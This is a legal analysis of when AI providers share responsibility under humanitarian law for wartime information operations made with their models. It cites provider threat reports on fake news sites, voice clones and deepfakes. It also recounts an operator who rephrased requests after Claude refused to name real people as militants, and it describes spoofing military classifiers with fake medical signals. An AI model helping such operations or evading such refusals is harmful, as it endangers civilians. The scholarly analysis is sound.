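# Legal responsibility of AI providers whose tools generate wartime information operations

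## What are wartime information operations, and what do AI providers supply to them?

A wartime information operation is the organised use of information, by or for a party to a conflict (a state or organised armed group fighting in it), to influence, mislead or frighten an adversary or a civilian population. For most of the twentieth century, these operations used leaflets, loudspeakers and radio, and much of this activity later moved to social media. In the last few years, the people who run them have also had access to generative AI models, which produce text, images, speech and video on request. A provider is a company that develops such a model and makes it available, whether by hosting it on its own servers, supplying it under contract or offering it for download. Providers rarely choose the message or its target, but some of the messages break the law of war and a few may amount to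 international crimes, which raises the question of when the provider shares legal responsibility.

Writers use different terms for these operations. Rodenhäuser and D’Cunha (2023), in *Foghorns of war*, base their definition on the military doctrine of states such as China, France and the United States, and it matches the one above fairly closely. Both are legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), whose readings of the law of war are influential but do not bind states or courts. Military writers also use "cognitive warfare", which Devidal (2026), in *Cognitive warfare*, treats as an umbrella term for both the older attempts to change what people believe and attempts to interfere with how they think. AI companies mostly write about "covert influence operations", which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. That category includes peacetime election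 campaigns and excludes propaganda that an army publishes under its own name, so the number of cases in a provider's threat report does not show how often its tools were used in wartime operations.

### Propaganda, deception, incitement and targeting

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how armed conflicts are fought and protects people who are not fighting. Its main sources are the Geneva Conventions, their Protocols and custom. It treats different kinds of message very differently.

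Propaganda is communication meant to persuade, such as a broadcast urging an enemy population to turn against its own government. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha accept that IHL does not prohibit such a broadcast, and no rule of IHL protects the truth as such.

An army may try to deceive enemy soldiers and their commanders, for example by sending fake radio traffic that suggests an attack from the wrong direction. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, lists misinformation among the permitted ruses of war, provided the ruse breaks no other rule. Devidal applies the same reasoning to AI, which an army may use to deceive the enemy if the army otherwise complies with international humanitarian law.

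Incitement means urging others to commit a crime. A post in a soldiers' messaging group telling them to shoot their prisoners would qualify.

Targeting-related disinformation is false information that misstates who or what is at a place and that leads people to be attacked or to move into danger. For example, someone might announce that a road under shellfire is open for evacuation, or that a clinic full of patients is a barracks.

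Real campaigns mix these and may add intimidation, such as false air raid alarms. The four are much the same task for a model. Drafting a fake evacuation notice takes no more skill than drafting a real one, and a provider cannot always tell from the request whether the notice is fake.

### What a model adds

AI providers mostly supply wartime information operations with automated labour. Corn (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, expects generative AI to turn information operations from labour-intensive work of limited reach into automated operations, but stresses that using it this way is not in itself unlawful. Providers' own records support the point about labour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a French advertising agency that used Anthropic's model, Claude, to fill about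 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages. Of these articles, 318 were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, and they typically supported its government, including in its tensions with Rwanda.

AI tools have also made voices and faces easier to fake. In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group described videos from a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that combined real footage of a journalist with new material read in what was probably an AI clone of the journalist's voice. An operation that Anthropic linked to the exiled Iranian opposition group MEK used Claude to read roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in live conversations with his contacts. Other users sought help with administrative work, including campaign manuals, job descriptions and scoring sheets for the propagandists on staff.

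AI providers do not supply the audience for these posts. The best evidence that the audience matters comes from Rybar, a pro-Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) traces seven short posts that a Rybar-linked user generated with a single prompt. Six appeared on X, each on a different account. The most successful got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 views on an account with 827. This was not a controlled experiment, because the texts differed, but follower numbers explain a gap of that size much more easily than wording does.

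Other investigators reached roughly the same conclusion. Anthropic found that most of the content it uncovered drew little or no genuine engagement, and that the material reached the largest real audiences when state media broadcast it on radio and television. The Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no breakthrough for information operations in the uses it observed. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, concluded that AI had improved Iran's tactics in the 2026 war without changing its strategy, though Iran's internet blackouts left large gaps in the evidence. These findings matter legally because courts deciding whether someone is liable for helping with a crime generally consider how much difference the help made.

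### Documented uses in current wars

Investigators often grade an information operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One, where content stays within one community on one platform, to Category Six, where public exposure is greatest.

The nearest thing to a documented case of AI-assisted targeting-related disinformation comes from the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, a study for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025) traced a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that they named PRISONBREAK. At 12:05 p.m. on 23 June, while Israeli aircraft were reportedly still bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of the strike. Several international news outlets ran it as real. From 12:36, eighteen minutes after the last reported strike,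 the accounts told people in Tehran that the area was safe and urged them to go to the prison and free the inmates. One of these posts drew 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. The others drew almost no attention, and the appeal failed to bring people to the prison.

The accounts' use of "safe" was accurate in one sense, since the bombing had stopped. But they were posing as ordinary Iranians and sending civilians towards a site that had been under attack within the hour. Fittarelli and colleagues consider an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working under its close supervision, the most likely operator. They do not treat the attribution as conclusive, and they rate American involvement as a weaker but real possibility. They rely on visual flaws, posting times and account data, a type of evidence that identifies likely operators but gives little indication of whose model made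 a video.

When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, Iranian institutions were using AI as well. Anthropic removed three accounts that it linked to named state propaganda bodies. One user wrote in the voice of a Revolutionary Guards spokesperson, and a campaign about the war attributed false claims to Western research institutes such as RAND and Brookings. Anthropic placed the activity in Category Three, which here meant that the content appeared on several platforms and that channels sympathetic to the Guards shared it.

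Cyabra's *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* (2026), however, attributes over 145 million views in under two weeks, across four platforms, to a coordinated campaign of deepfakes and fake accounts. The figure needs caution because Cyabra sells analysis of such campaigns, and view counts don't show how many people saw the content or were persuaded by it. But if it is even roughly right, providers can't count on such campaigns having low reach.

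In the Sudan case, Anthropic linked a single account, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its user ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, compiled dossiers on UN experts who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan, and ghost-wrote testimony for the UN Human Rights Council under the borrowed name of a real Sudanese human rights organisation. This case was also Category Three. Anthropic states in its overview of trends that the testimony was delivered in a live session, but leaves this unconfirmed in the detailed case study.

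A Russian operator in the Central African Republic got further, to Category Four, because he had a radio station. He used Claude to produce daily material for Radio Lengo Songo, which was founded by the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation. He also forged defence ministry documents. He asked for content naming real individuals as militants, to draw security action against them. Of all the requests in Anthropic's account, this was the most likely to get somebody killed. Claude refused, and he switched to claims from anonymous sources.

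In the war over Ukraine, wartime operations are often hard to distinguish from ordinary political influence. *The Bear Necessities* (Sadowski and Wahlstrom, 2026) describes a pro-Russian network of influence outlets that mobilised to support the front and has since turned back towards global aims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports a similar case from August 2026, in which Russian users of ChatGPT promoted a sham research institute and wrote for a German-language Telegram channel that routinely attacked Ukraine. Their posts got few views, although the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Criticising Ukraine to German readers may be part of Russia's war effort, but it is very different from the conduct IHL was written to prevent.

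### Four ways a model reaches an operation

What a provider knows about an operation, and whether it could stop it, depends largely on how the user got the model.

The threat reports describe many anonymous accounts on hosted chatbots, as one would expect from reports written by hosted providers. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, but users in both countries got in through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. A hosted provider holds its users' prompts, which can reveal a lot. The Iranian users, for example, repeatedly named their own institutions. Providers find such users through automated detection and outside tips, and can then close their accounts. They cannot track the text once it leaves their service, so they may never learn what effect it had.

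Suppose instead that the provider has flagged an account and left it open. Someone at the company then knows or suspects what the user is doing, and the company keeps serving them. Published reports contain no clear wartime example, since companies write them about accounts they have closed. The closest parallel involves a Chinese user, linked to law enforcement, who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused. OpenAI found that the user later returned and asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, so the account had stayed open after the refusal. However, the model refuses automatically, so its refusal does not prove that any employee had read the conversation.

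Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and run the model without the provider's servers or supervision. The Chinese user's reports described an effort that used at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and locally run copies of two such models, DeepSeek and Qwen. A Russian centre now under US sanctions also ran its own AI server. When a model runs locally, its developer receives no prompts, has no account to close and cannot recall the copy. The developer made all its decisions before release, when it chose what to train out of the model and what release terms to set.

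The provider is most involved when a defence ministry commissions a system. It then knows its customer and normally the purpose, and it may adapt the model or keep staff on the project. None of the operations described above is known to have worked this way. PRISONBREAK may have involved a contractor, but a contractor that uses another company's model to run fake accounts is that company's customer. Anthropic reports a growing trade in influence as a service, where advertising and technology firms run campaigns for paying clients. These firms stand between the provider and the government behind the campaign, so a provider can sell to a business in good standing without knowing that the work relates to a war.

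### Kinds of responsibility

Most of the law on wartime information focuses first on the speaker. *Disinformation in the Age of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Hamilton, 2026) argues that existing responses to disinformation risk addressing the wrong questions once AI generates it, and ends by considering regulation of the technology itself. Existing law can already apply to a supplier in several ways, each with a different defendant and different consequences.

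Under the law of state responsibility, a government that breaks its international obligations must stop and make reparation. Rules of attribution decide when a private company's conduct counts as the state's, for example because the company acted on the state's instructions or under its control. Attribution is a finding against the state and does not by itself make the company liable.

Individual criminal responsibility applies to people, who can go to prison. The accused are usually commanders or propagandists, but in principle they could be executives or engineers. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha cite a commander whom the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted of war crimes after he deliberately spread fear to drive the inhabitants out of a city. Prosecutors must also prove a mental element, which is the knowledge or intent required to make the conduct criminal. Corporate criminal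 responsibility puts the company on trial, and the penalty is usually a fine. Many national legal systems provide for this, but the International Criminal Court tries only individuals.

Civil responsibility allows a victim or a bereaved family to sue the company for compensation, but they have to connect its conduct to the harm. Under regulatory responsibility, a public authority enforces the company's own duties, such as assessing risks or refusing to serve a person on a sanctions list, even if there is no victim. The same supply contract could lead to a civil suit in one country and a regulator's fine in another, with no prosecution anywhere.

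The difference between committing a wrong and helping with one applies across these categories. If an officer writes and sends a message telling troops to kill prisoners, the officer commits the wrong, while a company whose model translated the message has at most helped. In criminal law, such help is called aiding and abetting, and it requires a substantial effect on the other person's crime and whatever mental state the court demands. Civil law in some countries and the law between states have their own versions.

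Helping someone normally creates legal responsibility only if what they did was unlawful. Much of what providers ban, such as networks of fake accounts praising one side in a war, does not breach IHL. If the PRISONBREAK posts broke no law, the company whose model made the Evin video was not an accomplice, even if its staff knew about the whole operation as it happened. The company could still have breached a duty of its own, such as one owed to a regulator.

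## Which information operations does humanitarian law forbid?

### Ruses and propaganda

Article 37(2) of Additional Protocol I allows an army to deceive its enemy if the ruse breaks no other rule and does not invite the enemy's confidence in legal protection.

Most military uses of synthetic media meet both conditions. A deepfake is a fabricated recording or image in which someone appears to say or do something they never did. *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen and Crocket, 2020) classifies two examples as mere ruses: a faked message from a commander that sends enemy troops or supplies to the wrong place, and a faked video that contains inaccurate intelligence.

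Article 37 concerns the adversary, so it does not authorize lying to civilians. However, the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an influential but non-binding statement of the law on cyber operations, treats leaflets and propaganda broadcasts as generally lawful even when aimed at civilians (quoted in Just Security). A party could therefore use an AI-generated newsreader to tell the enemy population, falsely, that its army has collapsed. This would not violate IHL, but it might violate human rights law, which still applies in war.

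To show a breach of IHL, a lawyer must identify a specific prohibition. Many such prohibitions are in Additional Protocol I, which neither Israel nor the United States has joined, so the case against either has to rest on customary law. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha regard the main limits as universally agreed and binding on armed groups as well as states.

### Encouraging violations

In 1983 the CIA supplied the contras, the armed opposition in Nicaragua, with a manual on psychological operations. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, examined the manual in *Nicaragua v. United States of America* (1986). The manual expressly discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians, but it also discussed the possible need to shoot civilians who tried to leave a town. It advised the "neutralization" of local judges and officials for propaganda purposes after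 a sham trial.

In paragraph 220 of the judgment, the Court held that the United States had an obligation not to encourage people or groups engaged in the conflict to violate Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions. That article sets minimum standards for the treatment of people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. The Court derived the obligation from the duty to "ensure respect" for the Conventions, which it regarded as a general principle of humanitarian law as well as a treaty commitment. Judge Roberto Ago had serious reservations about how readily the Court equated the treaties with customary law. But at least some states have since adopted the rule. Costa Rica, for example, repeats the Court's wording in its official position and applies it to digital platforms.

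The breach requires an audience engaged in the conflict and a message that encourages conduct that violates IHL. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha point out that the ICJ made its finding about circumstances where such violations were likely or foreseeable. Nobody has to prove that the audience obeyed. The Court judged the American conduct separately from that of the contras, and did not decide whether the contras had committed the violations that Nicaragua alleged.

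A modern version of the manual might be a voice message, in a clone of a militia commander's voice, telling his fighters to shoot anyone who leaves a village after dark. The party that sent it would be in breach even if it had also sent them a lecture on the Geneva Conventions. A message urging the same fighters to storm an enemy barracks would be lawful, since IHL permits attacks on soldiers. A party might also fake an enemy general's order to execute detainees, hoping to disgrace the enemy when his troops carry it out. This looks like a ruse, but it fails the first condition in Article 37(2) because it encourages a violation. (Direct and public incitement to genocide is a separate crime with its own elements.)

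### Terrorising civilians and threatening soldiers

Article 51(2) of the Protocol prohibits acts or threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among the civilian population. The leading case is against Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted him in 2003 over a campaign of sniping and shelling against the city's civilians. Its appeals judges held in 2006 that prosecutors need not prove that civilians actually felt terror, and that terror need not be the only aim as long as it is the main one. Galić's forces used actual violence, so the case is not a direct precedent for messages, but the Protocol's ban on threats plainly covers some of them.

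Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha write that hacking a city's alert system to play false air raid alarms every night could be unlawful if the aim is to keep the inhabitants in a state of terror or to displace them. Jensen and Crocket have similar concerns about fake videos announcing an imminent nuclear attack, biological attack or natural disaster. The attack videos fit Article 51(2) fairly well, but the disaster video does not, because a natural disaster is not a threat of violence by anyone. For that video, a lawyer would have to rely on the broader but weaker duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

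Purpose is usually the hardest element to prove. An alarm that clears a road for an armoured column may frighten thousands of people without terror being its primary purpose. Generative AI could occasionally make purpose easier to prove, since a user who asks a hosted model for a video that will make a city panic has stated that purpose in writing.

Frightening enemy soldiers is lawful within limits. A party may tell them that they will die if they hold their position, but it may not declare that it will accept no surrender, which lawyers call denying quarter. The declaration is a violation even if no one carries it out. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha also regard threats to kill, rape or torture captured or wounded soldiers as violations. A party could use a model to write a personal message to each of several hundred soldiers in a besieged garrison, naming his family and urging him to surrender.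 If the party added that prisoners would be shot, each message would be a separate violation.

### Perfidy and fake surrenders

Article 37(1) of Additional Protocol I prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, but does not prohibit perfidy itself. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to trust that he is entitled to legal protection, or obliged to give it, with the intent to betray that trust. Examples include feigning surrender, injury or civilian status.

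Jensen and Crocket illustrate the rule with a commander defending a city. He receives a video, faked by the attackers, in which his own chief of defence staff announces that the attackers have agreed to surrender and orders him to stand down. His soldiers stop fighting, and the attackers enter the city and open fire. This is perfidy, because the defenders held their fire believing that the law protected a surrendering enemy.

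Suppose a fake video shows the chief of defence staff ordering his own troops to lay down their arms, and they obey. If the attackers take them prisoner and treat them properly, the video is probably a lawful ruse, because nobody has betrayed the troops' confidence in the law. Shooting them as they surrender would be a war crime whether or not a fake video was involved.

Jensen and Crocket argue that it is a ruse to send troops a fake order that moves them to a compromised position where the enemy captures or kills them. This fits the text of Article 37 better than the suggestion in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* (2025) that such an order could be perfidy, because troops who follow what they believe to be their general's order are relying on the chain of command, not on legal protection. The paper's example of a fake medical evacuation is a stronger case of perfidy, since the enemy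 lowers his guard precisely because the law protects the wounded.

The result required for perfidy also varies. The NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research centre in Estonia, notes in *Perfidy and ruses of war* that the US military's manual does not rule out such deception when the aim is to capture enemy personnel. The crime is also narrower than the treaty rule. Price (2020) stresses that it covers only perfidy used to cause death or injury. According to the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guides to international crimes, the International Criminal Court's version leaves out capture and has no international case law. A fake surrender that ended in a bloodless capture could therefore breach the Protocol without being a crime that the Court can try.

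Armies increasingly use software to classify what their sensors detect, which raises the question of whether a machine can be the target of perfidy. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) describes a hypothetical convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts humanitarian transponder codes. The defender's system classifies the convoy as medical and recommends holding fire. A few minutes later, the convoy launches armed drones that kill people.

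Article 37 is hard to apply to a classifier because it refers to confidence and belief, and a classifier has neither. White and colleagues propose a functional test, under which a system relied on a signal if it withheld an otherwise lawful attack because of that signal. They also argue that the opposite reading would punish compliance, since the armies with the most law-abiding systems would be the easiest to exploit and would soon have a reason to make those systems ignore medical signals. Their reading is persuasive as policy, and the text probably permits it, because commanders who configure a system to spare ambulances are themselves trusting the signal.

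The argument matters less for recognised codes, because Article 18 of the Protocol already extends the rules against misuse of the red cross emblem to the distinctive signals of medical units. Sending a false signal can therefore be unlawful even if nobody dies. White and colleagues also describe a harder scenario, in which an attacker broadcasts apparently random noise designed to make the enemy's classifier identify it as a medical convoy. This noise is not a recognised signal, so the legal case would depend on their functional reading of perfidy.

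### Prisoners and relief workers

Some prohibitions apply even when the information is true. Article 13 of the Third Geneva Convention protects prisoners of war against "insults and public curiosity", and the Fourth Convention gives similar protection to civilian internees. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha explain that the rule protects prisoners' dignity, their safety during and after captivity, and their families. They conclude that sharing prisoners' images, recorded interrogations or private messages will often breach it.

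If a party uses AI to animate a real prisoner's photograph so that he appears to denounce his own army, the video exposes him in much the same way as a real recording would, and puts him at greater risk when he goes home. If the party invents a prisoner who resembles no real person, there is no one whose dignity or family the rule could protect, so the video is probably ordinary propaganda unless it breaks another rule.

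IHL protects relief operations and personnel but not their reputation, so a party may criticise an aid agency, for example over missing funds. Articles 70 and 71 of the Protocol require parties to allow and facilitate impartial relief operations once they have agreed to them, and to respect and protect relief personnel. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha conclude that disinformation intended to obstruct relief is "difficult to reconcile with IHL", including when a leader hires a private company to spread it. Their wording is more cautious here than on encouraging violations.

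They are firmer about information that foreseeably leads to violence. In their view, a party fails to "respect" relief workers if it stirs up anger against them, or creates a false picture of their work, in circumstances where attacks are to be expected. An AI-generated video of an aid convoy unloading rifles at a rebel checkpoint would be a strong case. The breach would depend on what viewers are likely to do, even though the party that made the video never touches the convoy.

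### False information that leads people to be attacked

Humanitarian law has no specific rule on targeting-related disinformation. Which rules apply depends on who receives the false information, who opens fire and what the sender was trying to achieve.

A fake evacuation notice might send families down a particular road. If the sender then shells the road, it has attacked civilians, and the notice is evidence that it meant to. If the sender wants the families there so that the enemy will hesitate to fire on its tanks, it breaches Article 51(7) of the Protocol, which forbids parties to direct the movement of civilians to shield military operations. The case is harder if the sender only wants to block the road with traffic and the enemy then bombs the road.

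The most useful rule here is Article 57(1), which requires parties to take constant care to spare civilians in military operations. CCDCOE's *Contesting and redirecting ongoing attacks*, a worked scenario in its online Cyber Law Toolkit, describes this as a duty to mitigate risk and prevent harm, and says the duty becomes more demanding as the danger to civilians rises. The Toolkit takes "military operations" to include activities that armed forces carry out with a view to combat, or that relate to hostilities. A fake notice timed to a bombardment fits that description, but a network of invented news sites that praises a government probably does not.

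Jensen and Crocket apply the duty of constant care to their example of a fake surrender video. In the example, the news spreads from the soldiers to the civilians, who leave their shelters to celebrate and are in the street when the shooting starts. Jensen and Crocket conclude that the attackers may have breached the duty even though the video was never meant for civilians.

The duty of constant care is also the best test of whether the PRISONBREAK posts urging people to go to Evin Prison were lawful. If an Israeli agency ran the accounts, the answer depends largely on whether it knew that the strikes were over. Checking with the air force would have shown some care, but posting without checking would have risked the lives of anyone who believed the posts. The appeal's failure may also matter. CCDCOE finds hints in the literature and in state practice that failing to take precautions in an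 attack is not a violation if no harm follows, though it is unclear whether the same would apply to constant care.

*Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions* warns that altered satellite images could make civilian areas look like military objectives and lead to unlawful attacks. If a party doctors an image to show a command post in the courtyard of a working hospital, and its own artillery then fires on the hospital, the party is responsible for the attack and can hardly rely on its own forgery to justify it. The party must also do everything feasible to verify a target, so using an unchecked image may put it in breach even if the officers involved were honestly mistaken.

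If the party instead passes the image to an allied militia, the rule against encouraging violations fits badly, because the party has not urged the militia to attack a hospital. The militia thinks it is attacking a headquarters, and if its mistake was reasonable, it may not have committed a violation. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha's argument about relief workers fits better. IHL also requires parties to respect and protect medical units, and if "respect" rules out provoking others to violence, it should also rule out tricking them into it.

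Calling a named civilian a fighter does not change that person's legal status, which depends on what the person does. Under Article 50 of the Protocol, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Claude did not comply with the Russian operator in the Central African Republic who wanted real people named as militants. If it had, and the security forces were known to kill suspects, the material would have come close to encouraging unlawful killing. If the forces usually arrested suspects, the more likely violation would have been arbitrary detention, which falls mainly under human rights law.

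### Control of the weapon or foreseeable harm

A deception may involve no readable message. Corn's *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* discusses generative systems that produce false radar, acoustic and thermal signatures to fool enemy sensors. Such a system might hide a unit and convince the enemy that the unit is somewhere else. If the enemy then fires on the false location and kills civilians who live there, both sides have contributed to their deaths.

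As Corn points out, the problem is old. On D-Day the Allies dropped dummy parachutists over inhabited parts of Normandy to draw German troops away from the beaches. Nobody doubts that military deception of this general kind is lawful, but how the law treats its consequences for civilians remains unclear and depends heavily on the facts.

Article 49 of the Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. A false radar signature is not violent, so the prohibition on attacking civilians covers it only if the deceiver is responsible for the enemy's missile strike. One possible basis for that responsibility is control of the missile. Under Rule 45 of the Oslo Manual, a non-binding restatement by a group of experts, a person who seizes control of a weapon system is responsible for its later use, to an extent that depends on how much control they had and for how long. On this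 view, someone who hacks a missile and steers it into an apartment block has attacked the people inside, even if someone else launched it.

Foreseeability is a looser connection than control. Corn reads the Manual as allowing responsibility where civilian harm was foreseeable, at least under the general duties of precaution. But breaching those duties has less serious consequences than deliberately attacking civilians, which is a war crime. The Statute of the International Criminal Court contains no crime of failing to take constant care. The choice between control and foreseeability may therefore decide whether there is any crime to which someone else could be an accomplice.

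CCDCOE applies these ideas to a scenario in which two states, A and B, try to redirect missiles. In one incident, B takes over A's missile and sends it into a civilian neighbourhood in A. CCDCOE concludes that B has launched its own attack and violated the ban on attacking civilians, even though it acted to protect its own people.

In another incident, states A and B struggle for control of the missile, and it crashes in a neighbourhood in B. Investigators cannot establish which state controlled it at the last moment when either could have prevented the crash. B's hack does not count as an attack, because B did not direct it against the adversary. B may still have breached its duties of precaution if it could have predicted that interfering would endanger its own population. CCDCOE also suggests that A may have had to secure the missile against hacking as far as feasible, but acknowledges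 that no explicit state practice supports this yet.

The requirement that an attack be "against the adversary" leaves a gap when a party harms its own civilians. In a CCDCOE scenario, B deliberately diverts a missile towards its own civilians so that it can accuse A of a war crime. CCDCOE finds no attack by B and turns to the human right to life instead. A party that used false signals to draw enemy fire onto its own people, perhaps to obtain footage, would probably not be carrying out an attack either.

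False signals give the deceiver a degree of control somewhere between hacking a missile and lying to a general. If a decoy transmitter on the roof of an occupied building attracts an incoming missile, the deceiver has effectively chosen where the missile lands. When a forged report persuades a targeting officer to order a strike, however, a person still had the chance to check it. Corn finds it much harder to treat corrupting an adversary's decisions as control, and warns that doing so might relieve the adversary of its own duty to take precautions. That risk seems manageable, since under CCDCOE's analysis, both sides can be responsible for the same missile. But the difference between forged reports and decoy transmitters will shrink as armies automate more of the checking.

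### Where Corn and the ICRC's advisers differ

Corn writes that IHL leaves "substantial leeway" for information operations because they are a non-forcible method of war. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha, both ICRC advisers, object to calling the law lenient and insist that it limits what parties may do. They still agree with Corn on a good deal. Corn accepts that generative AI makes it easier for belligerents to spread terror among civilians or incite unlawful violence, and the advisers accept that propaganda and most deception are lawful. All three would probably agree on whether the fake surrender and the nightly alarms are lawful.

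Corn's position resembles the one in *Addressing the Gray Zone Between the Law of War and Information Operations*, which relies on the principle that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Under that principle, anyone who wants to condemn an operation has to find a rule that prohibits it. Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha instead begin with the people whom IHL protects and ask whether an operation would foreseeably expose them to harm. The choice of starting point makes no difference for a generated newsreader, but it matters a great deal for the forged aid convoy, where Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha interpret a general duty to respect relief workers as a limit on what a party may publish about those workers.

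Rodenhäuser and D'Cunha argue that a party can breach its own obligations by provoking others to violence that it should have expected. Corn is reluctant to shift responsibility away from the force that fires, but the two positions are not direct opposites, because he writes about deceiving enemy weapons and they write about inflaming a population. An enemy army has its own duty to verify targets and usually some means of doing so, whereas an angry crowd has no such procedures, so it is more reasonable to hold the party that provoked the crowd responsible.

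Corn has the stronger case on ordinary propaganda and on lies told to enemy commanders, because Article 37 explicitly permits misinformation. The ICRC reading is more convincing where a party knows that its false information is likely to get protected people killed. But it relies on broad terms such as "respect" and "constant care", and few states have said how much those terms cover. The Just Security article calls for lawyers to revisit the assumption that disinformation short of perfidy is generally lawful in war. It also describes that assumption as the traditional one, which suggests that the wider reading has yet to gain acceptance.

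## Does humanitarian law bind an AI company or its staff?

Humanitarian law mostly regulates the parties to a conflict, and an AI company is almost never one of them. *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations* (Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a Swiss institute for humanitarian and human rights law, think the law treats technology companies. The outside experts consulted for the paper, including Corn and a director at Microsoft, did not necessarily agree with it.

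### Companies and their employees

Greipl and colleagues conclude that international humanitarian law in principle places no obligations directly on technology companies. It binds a company's employees, like other civilians, when their acts take place in the context of an armed conflict and are associated with it. National law can also impose duties on the company, enforceable by civil, regulatory or criminal penalties.

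A narrow exception applies to companies that join the fighting. A company cannot be a party to a war between states, although its employees could become part of a state's armed forces. In a conflict involving armed groups, a company could in principle become a party if it was organised enough and its own part in the hostilities was serious enough. Selling access to a model would almost certainly not meet that standard.

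A war crime must be linked to an armed conflict. In *Kunarac* (2002), the appeals judges of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tested that link by asking whether the conflict had played a substantial part in the accused's ability or decision to commit the crime, in how he committed it, or in its purpose. The act can happen far from the fighting, so distance alone does not put an engineer in California outside the law.

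Suppose a defence ministry at war hires an AI company, and one of the company's engineers tunes a model on captured letters so that it writes convincing surrender appeals. Her work is probably linked to the conflict, because the war is the reason for it and the ministry will use the result in the war. If so, IHL binds her, but she has not broken it, since surrender appeals are lawful. If she tunes the model to add that prisoners will be shot, she is helping to produce threats that IHL forbids, and whether she has committed a crime depends on the law of complicity. The link to the conflict would be much weaker if she tuned a model to sort the ministry's invoices.

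Another engineer maintains a public chatbot, fixing crashes that affect millions of people. One user, a militia officer, asks the chatbot to translate an order to kill prisoners. The officer's request is plainly associated with the conflict, but the engineer's repairs probably are not, because he would have made them without a war and does not know that the officer exists. His position would change if he restored the officer's access after a colleague told him who the officer was and what the officer was doing.

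### When employees lose protection from attack

IHL also protects a technology company's employees and property, which are normally civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, whether or not they have broken the law. IHL does not forbid adult civilians to take part, although an enemy that captures them may prosecute them under its own law. An engineer could therefore become a lawful target without breaking IHL, and a salesman who knowingly helped with a war crime might still be protected from attack.

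In guidance from 2009, the ICRC set three conditions for direct participation, all of which must be met:

- The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to cause death, injury or destruction to protected people or objects.
- The harm would result directly from the act, or from a coordinated military operation of which the act is an integral part.
- The act is specifically designed to cause that harm in support of one party and to the detriment of another.

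States and experts still disagree about parts of this guidance, but the Tallinn Manual 2.0 generally accepts the three conditions. If in doubt, an attacker must presume that a civilian is not taking part.

Greipl and colleagues apply the conditions to companies that develop malware or sell "zero-day vulnerabilities", which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. They compare these companies' employees to munitions workers. Lawyers widely accept that making and selling weapons is not direct participation, so Greipl and colleagues conclude that the same is true of making and selling cyber tools. The argument is even stronger for a general-purpose language model, which is further from any harm than an artillery shell or malware. People who train such a model, or sell it to an army, should keep their protection from attack.

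However, the munitions analogy covers production and sale, and some employees may do more. Suppose a company sends an employee to a military headquarters to run the model during a battle. If he produces broadcasts praising the army, he is probably still protected, because the broadcasts do not directly cause the required harm. The 2009 guidance lists political propaganda among the activities that help sustain a war without amounting to direct participation.

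But he is probably taking a direct part in hostilities if he clones an enemy general's voice and orders a battalion into an ambush, because the fake order disrupts the enemy's deployment, forms part of the ambush and supports one side against the other. The closest example in Greipl and colleagues is a civilian who supplies exact coordinates for a particular strike. A fake evacuation notice could also qualify if it sends families onto a road just before the sender shells it, because harm to civilians counts as well as harm to soldiers.

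The employee loses protection only for as long as he takes part. That period is hard to measure when he schedules a message for the next morning. Greipl and colleagues report general agreement that a civilian may lose protection when he starts a delayed operation. They write that many would limit the loss to the period in which he controls the operation's deployment or effects. On that view, the employee would regain protection once he could no longer stop or change the message.

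Providers also share what they learn about hostile operations. Greipl and colleagues write that sharing threat intelligence to defend civilian objects is not direct participation in hostilities, but that sharing it to defend a military objective might be. Employees who warn a newspaper about fake accounts are therefore not participating directly, but they might be if they warn an army that someone is trying to deceive its commanders.

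### When a data centre becomes a target

Under Additional Protocol I, a company's servers are civilian objects unless they qualify as military objectives. To qualify, they must make an effective contribution to military action through their nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling them must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

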